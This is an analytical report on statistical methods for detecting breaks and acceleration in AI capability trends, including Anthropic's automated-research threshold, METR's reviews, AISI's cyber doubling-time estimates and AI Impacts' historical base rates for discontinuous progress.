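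Testing many measures also produces more false alarms. Suppose a team tracks 20 measures and tests each for an acceleration at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the measures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one test gives a false alarm. If each pair of measures has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 34%, and if the measures are identical, it is 5%. A team that reports only the most striking measure has a much higher false alarm rate than that measure's p-value suggests.

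The Bonferroni correction would require each measure to pass at the 0.25% level. When the noise and break date are known, this means the chance of detecting a rise from 15 to 19.5 on one measure falls from 51% to 13%. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the measures overlap.

A joint model uses the overlap between measures by treating each as a common trend plus its own error, and tests the common trend once. Suppose five measures each have noise of 1.5 points, and half of that noise's variance is shared. Averaging them lowers the noise to about 1.2 points and raises the power to detect the 1.3-fold acceleration from 51% to 70%. An analyst who treated the errors as independent would put the noise at 0.7 points and be far too confident. The shared portion of the variance is hard to estimate from ten models.

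The ECI already works partly this way, since it combines many benchmarks into one score before anyone tests for a break. But a break in a single ability, such as hacking, may hardly move the index. A team worried about one danger should name a measure of it in advance and test that measure separately.

### Anthropic's threshold of a doubling

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automating research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by a factor of two. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes this speedup roughly as compressing two years of progress into one. The company wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development, before the acceleration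 becomes extreme.

Only acceleration due to AI counts, because hiring more staff or buying more computing power can speed up progress without any such loop. Anthropic therefore rules the danger out if the overall pace of progress has not increased, reasoning that AI cannot then have accelerated it. If the pace has increased, the company must investigate why.

A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI progress can begin without changing the overall pace. If diminishing returns would have halved the pace and AI doubled it again, the pace would stay the same. Failing to detect an acceleration therefore does not rule out a feedback loop. Ruling out even an acceleration requires a test with high power, because a test that misses most accelerations cannot show that none occurred.

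Anthropic measures the pace with the AECI. The company takes each model's highest-scoring configuration, ignores models that don't advance its own frontier, fits two lines, and divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. For Mythos Preview, it placed the break at each of the three preceding models in turn and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

Most of that range could come from the length of the later segment. Suppose all earlier models lie on the old line, which rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview lies 5.8 points above it. A line to Mythos Preview from a model released six months earlier is 1.9 times as steep as the old one, and a line from a model released two months earlier is 3.6 times as steep. The same high score can therefore give a ratio just under the threshold of two or far above it. Anthropic reported all three ratios, which is much better than choosing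 one afterwards.

Ignoring models below the frontier also limits how later releases can change the ratio. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic explains that Claude Opus 4.7 did not affect the ratio, because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. This is reasonable for a measure of the company's best models, but if one model's lucky score raises the ratio, the ratio can fall only when another model beats that score, so lower-scoring releases cannot correct the mistake.

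Anthropic checked for false alarms by repeating the analysis at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it was new. This is the right kind of check, but a frontier of about eight models allows few trials. Even if none of five earlier releases had caused an alarm, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 45%.

#### How Anthropic judged two of its models

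Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards at Mythos Preview but decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. It gave four reasons:

- Interviews with the staff involved traced the identifiable gains to human research, with little help from earlier models. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate publicly.
- The slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so it says nothing yet about how much that model will speed up the next one.
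- Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.
- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution shrank when the company followed them up.

The third reason allows a rough estimate of how much productivity gains speed up progress. If the speed of progress grows as a fixed power of staff productivity, and doubling it takes a 40-fold productivity gain, then a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. The 12-fold gain that employees later reported in informal polls would make it about 1.6 times as fast. These figures depend on the formula and on employees' guesses, but they suggest that AI could bring the company much closer to the threshold without crossing it.

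The slope is also a weaker warning because AI's contribution shows up in the AECI only after it has helped produce better models. Anthropic relied most on its judgement that the model was not close to replacing researchers, and said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling due to AI. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the AECI (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3), statistically indistinguishable from Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Anthropic saw no further change of slope but called the evidence inconclusive. Its internal measures showed AI speeding up engineering execution more than research judgement, and these measures did not jump when staff began using Opus 5.

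These intervals imply errors of about 2.2 points per model, more than the 1.5 assumed above. They may also be too narrow. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index many times on a random 80% of the benchmarks, which understates the uncertainty, just as dropping a fifth of the models did for break dates. However, part of the error shifts all models by the same amount and so does not change the slope.

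With errors of 2.2 points, eight earlier models spread over two years and four quarterly models after a known break date, the difference between the slopes before and after the break has a standard error of about 4.1 points a year. A doubling from 13.6 to 27.2 points a year would then be 3.3 standard errors, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect it about 95% of the time. But the fourth model arrives a full year after the break, and by then a doubled rate would have put Anthropic's models a year ahead of the old trend. If the four models showed no acceleration, the data would rule out a doubling but not a 1.5-fold increase. Requiring an acceleration to be "sustained" reduces false alarms but causes this kind of delay.

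#### METR's reviews of the evidence

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6, which preceded Mythos Preview. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that the company's evidence did not establish this. It relied instead on its own evaluations and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

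The company's main evidence was the staff survey that METR criticised for its coarse questions. The company asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey therefore had very little power to detect a risk below that level, because the results would have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at zero.

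Anthropic then spoke to the five employees whose answers suggested a higher risk, and reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but warned that such follow-ups could bias the result. Checking only the alarming answers can remove false alarms, but it cannot identify employees who underestimated the model. In its original review, METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and expected the company to correct this.

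METR's more fundamental objection was that Anthropic had argued mainly against full automation. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously. An analyst looking only for full automation would miss this. METR recommended tracking earlier signs, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to research.

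Even when an acceleration is clear, how much of it is due to AI is uncertain. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, about 80% of it due to AI, which implies that AI alone makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. These central estimates put Anthropic below a doubling due to AI, although the interval for the overall acceleration extends well above two.

### Letting the costs set the bar

Whether a false alarm rate of 38% is too high depends on what an alarm leads to. If acting on a false alarm does harm F and failing to act on a real break does harm M, acting does less harm on average when the probability of a break exceeds F / (F + M). If a missed break is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 9%, so the 37% chance calculated earlier would justify acting. If the two are equally harmful, acting is justified only when a break is more likely than not.

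The same reasoning applies to choosing between methods. A strict method might have a false alarm rate of 5% but detect only half of real breaks, while the lax one detects 90% but has a false alarm rate of 38%. In 1,000 series with 200 breaks, the strict method makes 40 false alarms and misses 100 breaks, while the lax one makes 304 false alarms and misses 20. The lax method is better if a missed break does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm.

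Some responses to an alarm are far more disruptive and expensive than others, so they call for different standards of evidence. Running extra evaluations or interviewing research staff takes little effort, and a developer could do so after any alarm from the lax method. Delaying a release or halting a training run is much more disruptive and expensive. It also damages credibility if the alarm proves false, and staff who have sat through several false alarms may ignore a real one. The developer can therefore require stronger evidence for such measures, as long as further evidence will arrive in time. If the next informative model is six months away and the danger could materialise in three, waiting for a more reliable test could do as much harm as missing the break.

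## Extrapolating a short trend and judging the newest model

A developer that cannot wait for a reliable test must judge each new model as it arrives, usually by extending the line through the older models' scores and checking how far the new score is from it. Some distance is normal even if the old trend continues, and a prediction interval gives the range in which the new score should then fall.

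### The prediction interval for the next model

For a straight line fitted by least squares, the 95% interval is

predicted score ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

In this formula, n is the number of earlier models, and s is the residual standard deviation, the typical distance of their scores from the line. The time from the average date of the earlier models to the date of the new one is d, and S is the sum of the squared differences between the earlier dates and their average. The factor t widens the interval because s is an estimate.

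Each term under the root represents a different source of error. The 1 represents noise in the new model's own score, which more earlier data can't reduce. The 1/n represents error in the line's height. The last term, d²/S, represents error in the line's slope, which matters more as the forecast extends further beyond the data.

With six equally spaced models, the seventh lies 3.5 spacings from the average date, and S is 17.5. The terms 1, 0.17 and 0.70 add up to 1.87, which has a square root of 1.37. With four degrees of freedom, t is 2.78, so the 95% prediction interval for the next model extends 3.8 residual standard deviations either side of the line. If s is 1.5 ECI points, that is 5.7 points, or about 4.6 months of progress at 15 points a year. An analyst who knew the size of the noise exactly could use 1.96 instead of 2.78, and the interval would shrink to 4.0 points either side.

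The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of earlier models, with the same noise and rate of progress.

| Earlier models | Half-width in residual standard deviations | Half-width in ECI points | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23.2 | 34.8 | 28 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

Three models leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the noise, which raises t to 12.7. OpenAI's three numbered generations therefore give almost no basis for predicting a fourth. Beyond ten models, the prediction interval narrows slowly because most of its remaining width comes from the new model's own noise.

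Longer forecasts are less certain. If the six models came out quarterly, the prediction interval extends 5.7 points either side of the forecast for a model released three months after the last one, 7.9 points after a year and 11.4 after two.

A new model can fall inside the interval even after the trend has broken. If the rate doubled from 15 to 30 points a year just after the sixth quarterly model, the seventh would typically lie 3.75 points above the old line, well inside the interval. The eighth would typically lie 7.5 points above it, just outside the 6.4-point limit for that model, provided the analyst had not refitted the line to include the seventh. Even when the trend holds, one model in twenty falls outside the interval by chance, so a model outside it doesn't prove a break.

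Whether a new model appears to break the trend can depend on how widely earlier models scatter around it. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 AECI points above the line through Anthropic's eight earlier models. If those models were evenly spaced and scattered around the line by 1.5 points, the prediction interval for the next model would extend 4.7 points either side of the line, and Mythos Preview would fall outside it. If the scatter were 2.2 points, the error that Anthropic's later intervals imply, the interval would extend 6.8 points either side and include Mythos Preview.

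The formula also assumes that the new score is as precise as the old ones, but the newest models' scores are often the least precise. If the six earlier scores have noise of 1.5 points and the new one has noise of 2.2, the interval widens from 5.7 to about 7.2 points on either side.

### What the interval leaves out

The interval covers the error in fitting a straight line but not the possibility that the trend is curved, so a narrow interval can be badly wrong. In the earlier example, the rate rises steadily from 10 to 20 points a year over two years, and a straight line matches the curve to within 1.7 points. Nine quarterly scores with noise of 1.5 points would probably not reveal the difference. The 95% interval for a model one year later extends just over 6 points either side of the line, but by then the curve will be 9 points above the line.

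We can judge how much this matters by hiding the later data, making the forecast and comparing it with what happened. Ho and colleagues did this for the capability scores behind the ECI. They extended the trend among record-setting models as it stood at the start of September 2024, and it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult date, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model that month and every later model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

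The straight line's small miss at such an unfavourable moment is reassuring, but this is only one test. The models released in the following year all lie on one path, so they do not provide several independent checks. A year is also short enough that an error in the slope may look slight. A line that rises 4 points a year too slowly is 4 points too low after one year, but 12 points too low after three.

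Ho and colleagues also made a forecast that later models can test. They extended a rate of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) from October 2025 to October 2028. By their conversion, the result corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks (2.6 to 30 weeks). They call the extrapolation naive because it ignores changes in what drives the trend, such as a slowdown in the growth of computing power or AI systems that speed up research.

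Early results are consistent with a rate of 0.55 units, or about 13 ECI points a year. That rate would take the frontier from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 161 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5 in Epoch AI's September table, with an error of about 2 points. But a rate of 15 points a year would also have taken the frontier to 162.5, so the match does not confirm the exact rate.

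### How the fitting window changes a forecast

An analyst must also decide how far back to start the trend line. METR's January 2026 figures show how much the forecast depends on this choice. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes, and the table projects that value two years ahead at each of the doubling times METR published.

| Models used | Doubling time | 95% interval | Horizon after two years |
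|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | about 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | about 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | not given | about 1,570 hours |

The forecasts range from less than two weeks to about nine months of working time. The interval for the first row comes from METR's older task suite, which gave the same doubling time.

The published intervals do not cover the difference made by the choice of window. For models since 2023, the doubling-time interval of 107 to 161 days gives a forecast between about 120 and 600 hours, a fivefold range, while changing the window moves the central forecast by a factor of 22. The forecast also depends on the tasks. On the older suite, models since 2024 had a doubling time of 109 days, which gives about 550 hours instead of 1,570.

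Later estimates fall between METR's doubling times of 89 and 131 days. AISI refitted METR's data from o1-preview onwards and found that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.2 months, or every 4.0 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. If the 50% horizon grows at the same pace, 320 minutes becomes about 280 or 340 hours after two years. Both estimates are much closer to 131 days, even though their data start in late 2024. Estimates from a short window can evidently change as new models are added.

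The next model's measured horizon rarely shows which window was right. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and the three doubling times predicted horizons of roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours for it. METR measured 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours that contains all three predictions.

A trend fitted to a short window responds faster to a real change, but its slope is less precise. Suppose an analyst has ten quarterly models with noise of 1.5 points, and the rate changed halfway through. A line through all ten has a standard error of 0.7 points a year, but it misses the current rate by half the size of the change. A line through the last five has no such bias, but its standard error is 1.9. The shorter window gives the smaller typical error only if the rate changed by more than about 3.6 points a year. An analyst who doesn't know whether the rate changed therefore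 has no neutral choice of window, so it is better to publish the forecasts from several windows than the interval from one.

### AISI's cyber doubling times

AISI's estimates of hacking ability show how fitting a trend to a different period can make its pace appear to change. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the cyber tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from those taking a human expert less than ten minutes in early 2023 to those taking over an hour by mid-2025. It put the doubling time at roughly eight months, as an upper bound, an estimate AISI dates to November 2025. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months.

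The estimate fell by almost half in three months, but the pace of progress may not have changed in those months. The eight-month figure comes from a series that begins in 2023, while the later one covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. If progress sped up in late 2024, the average pace since 2023 would be slower than the average since the speedup. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found the same pattern in another cyber series, which it built using a version of METR's method and ten professional security experts. The doubling time was 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Both numbers come from one study, so the difference is entirely due to the window.

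In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded both" of AISI's trends. In May, AISI considered it too early to tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. It had found that leaving out any single model only moved its 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But that check cannot detect a problem with the tasks, which all the models share. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt.

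AISI could therefore tell that the two models lay above the old line, but not by how much. They also came out in the same month, so they provide almost no information about the slope of a new trend.

#### Updates since May 2026

By July, AISI described those two models' advances as among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. The doubling time became less certain after another study, published in the middle of the year, in which AISI ran frontier models with much larger computing budgets on several kinds of task, including cybersecurity and software engineering. With 50 million tokens, the time horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days, compared with 67 to 91 days on a smaller budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Newer models gain more from a large budget, so AISI concludes that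 the doubling rate depends partly on the budget the evaluator picks. The 4.7-month doubling time therefore describes progress under the cyber series' limit of 2.5 million tokens.

In December AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. It has stronger defences than the earlier 32-step range and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

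A failed forecast of this kind is better evidence than a retrospective check because AISI made it before knowing the result. It also fits a pattern, as cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that cyber progress in 2026 was faster than AISI predicted, even though the institute kept raising its forecasts. Repeated misses in the same direction suggest that the assumed trend was too slow, though one unexpected advance can cause several misses if the forecasts overlap in time.

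The test conditions weaken the comparison with the forecast. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the network's router gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended. The range also had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' standard protections for technical reasons. A forecast about the network as designed might have held longer, although AISI regards the result as a conservative estimate of what the models can do.

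Zero Energy also can't be used to estimate a new doubling time, because the success rate went from 0% to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The models that succeeded still differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

As of late November, AISI's blog listed no later post on the doubling time of the cyber series. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes a December statement in which AISI calls progress since April striking and sees "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow. Strong results continued after the first two models, which partly answers the question AISI left open in May. But without a measured rate, nobody can say whether the doubling time is now four months or two.

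### Sizing a jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has a way of comparing jumps across very different technologies. It expresses each jump as the time that the old trend would have needed to produce it:

size of jump = progress since the last record / earlier rate − years since the last record

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of ten to 100 years "moderate" and a larger jump "large".

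AI Impacts calculates the earlier rate as the average between two data points rather than by fitting a line, and a researcher chooses the starting point. After one jump, AI Impacts keeps the old rate as its best guess. It usually recognises a new, faster trend only at the third point. Sparse or erratic data can produce a large value by accident, so a researcher also judges whether each jump clearly departs from an established trend. AI Impacts calls the jumps that do "robust".

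#### The measure on a short series

The method can flag a point as a possible jump when it has only two predecessors, which is far too few when scores are noisy. Suppose two models released a quarter apart differ by 3.75 points, on a trend of 15 points a year, but the first scores 1.5 points too high and the second 1.5 points too low. The measured gain is 0.75 points, which implies an earlier rate of 3 points a year. The third model, released a quarter later, lies exactly on the true trend, 5.25 points above the second model's measured score. At 3 points a year, that gain represents 1.75 years of progress in one quarter, so the model registers as a jump of 18 months.

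More predecessors help, but the result still depends heavily on the last one's score. Suppose six quarterly models rise exactly 15 points a year, and the next scores 10 points above the sixth. The jump is 10/15 − 0.25 years, or 5 months. If the sixth model had scored 1.5 points too low, the jump would be 7.0 months, and if it had scored 1.5 points too high, 3.3 months. A low score for the sixth model increases the apparent gain and reduces the earlier rate, and both make the jump look larger.

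The prediction interval can replace the researcher's judgement of whether a jump is robust. With six earlier models and noise of 1.5 points, the interval's limit was 4.6 months of progress, so a 5-month jump is barely larger than noise could produce. Analysts who report jumps in months should also report that limit.

### Whether past technologies provide a prior for AI

An analyst could estimate prior odds of a break from the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. Twenty contained at least one jump of more than ten years' worth of progress, and 15 contained one of more than a century's worth. There were 88 jumps in all, 39 of them large. Only ten events produced a jump both large and robust, among them the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic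 telegraph cable.

These counts overstate how common jumps are in general, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that might have had them. It describes its results as a loose upper bound for similar trends. It also warns of unreliable sources and probable minor errors.

A bigger difficulty for AI is that jumps are measured in years of progress. Ten years of progress at 15 ECI points a year is 150 points, more than six times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On METR's measure, ten years at one doubling every seven months would multiply the time horizon by more than 100,000. The jump at Mythos Preview was worth about five months. AI capabilities could therefore break upwards from the trend enough to overwhelm every safeguard without coming near the threshold for even a moderate jump.

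In the two AI trends in its collection, AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, either in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition in 2012. It had only two years of earlier results to compare with AlexNet's. Neither finding rules out jumps equal to a few months or years of progress, which are the ones a developer of frontier models needs to anticipate.

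The base rate also depends on whether an analyst counts by data point or by year. AI Impacts found large, robust jumps at 1.4% of new data points, or about 0.001 times a year in each trend. Of the 19 models that have led the ECI outright since March 2023, 17 have the two predecessors that the method requires. At 1.4% each, the chance of at least one large jump among those 17 is 21%. At 0.001 a year, the chance over the same three and a half years is 0.35%. The estimates differ because historical data points are often far apart. For book production, AI Impacts had one every 50 or 100 years, whereas a new AI model has typically taken the lead every seven weeks.

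These priors lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The ten invented scores used to compare one line with two gave a Bayes factor of about 6 in favour of a break. That raises the probability of a break from 21% to 62% under one prior, but only from 0.35% to 2% under the other. Both priors are for jumps of more than a century, which are much larger than any break those scores might contain.

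The number of jumps also varied with the kind of measure. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while trends closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged 0.3. For example, nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years' worth of progress at once in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost-effectiveness of explosives. An ECI score could arguably belong to either group.

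Whether a data point counts as a jump can also depend on the type of curve assumed for the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. AI Impacts normally considers only straight lines and exponentials. On that basis it counted 17 jumps in two series of Royal Navy ship sizes, but there were none relative to a hyperbolic trend.

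The historical cases are more useful as examples of what can follow a jump. The 140-year jump in superconductor temperature in 1987 coincided with a rise in the rate of progress from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. The 19-year jump in the airspeed record in 1956 coincided with a rise from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. Because a jump can come with a change in slope, an analyst who has established a jump in AI capabilities should not assume that the old rate will return. It is harder to learn how often the old rate does return, because the collection was chosen for its dramatic cases.
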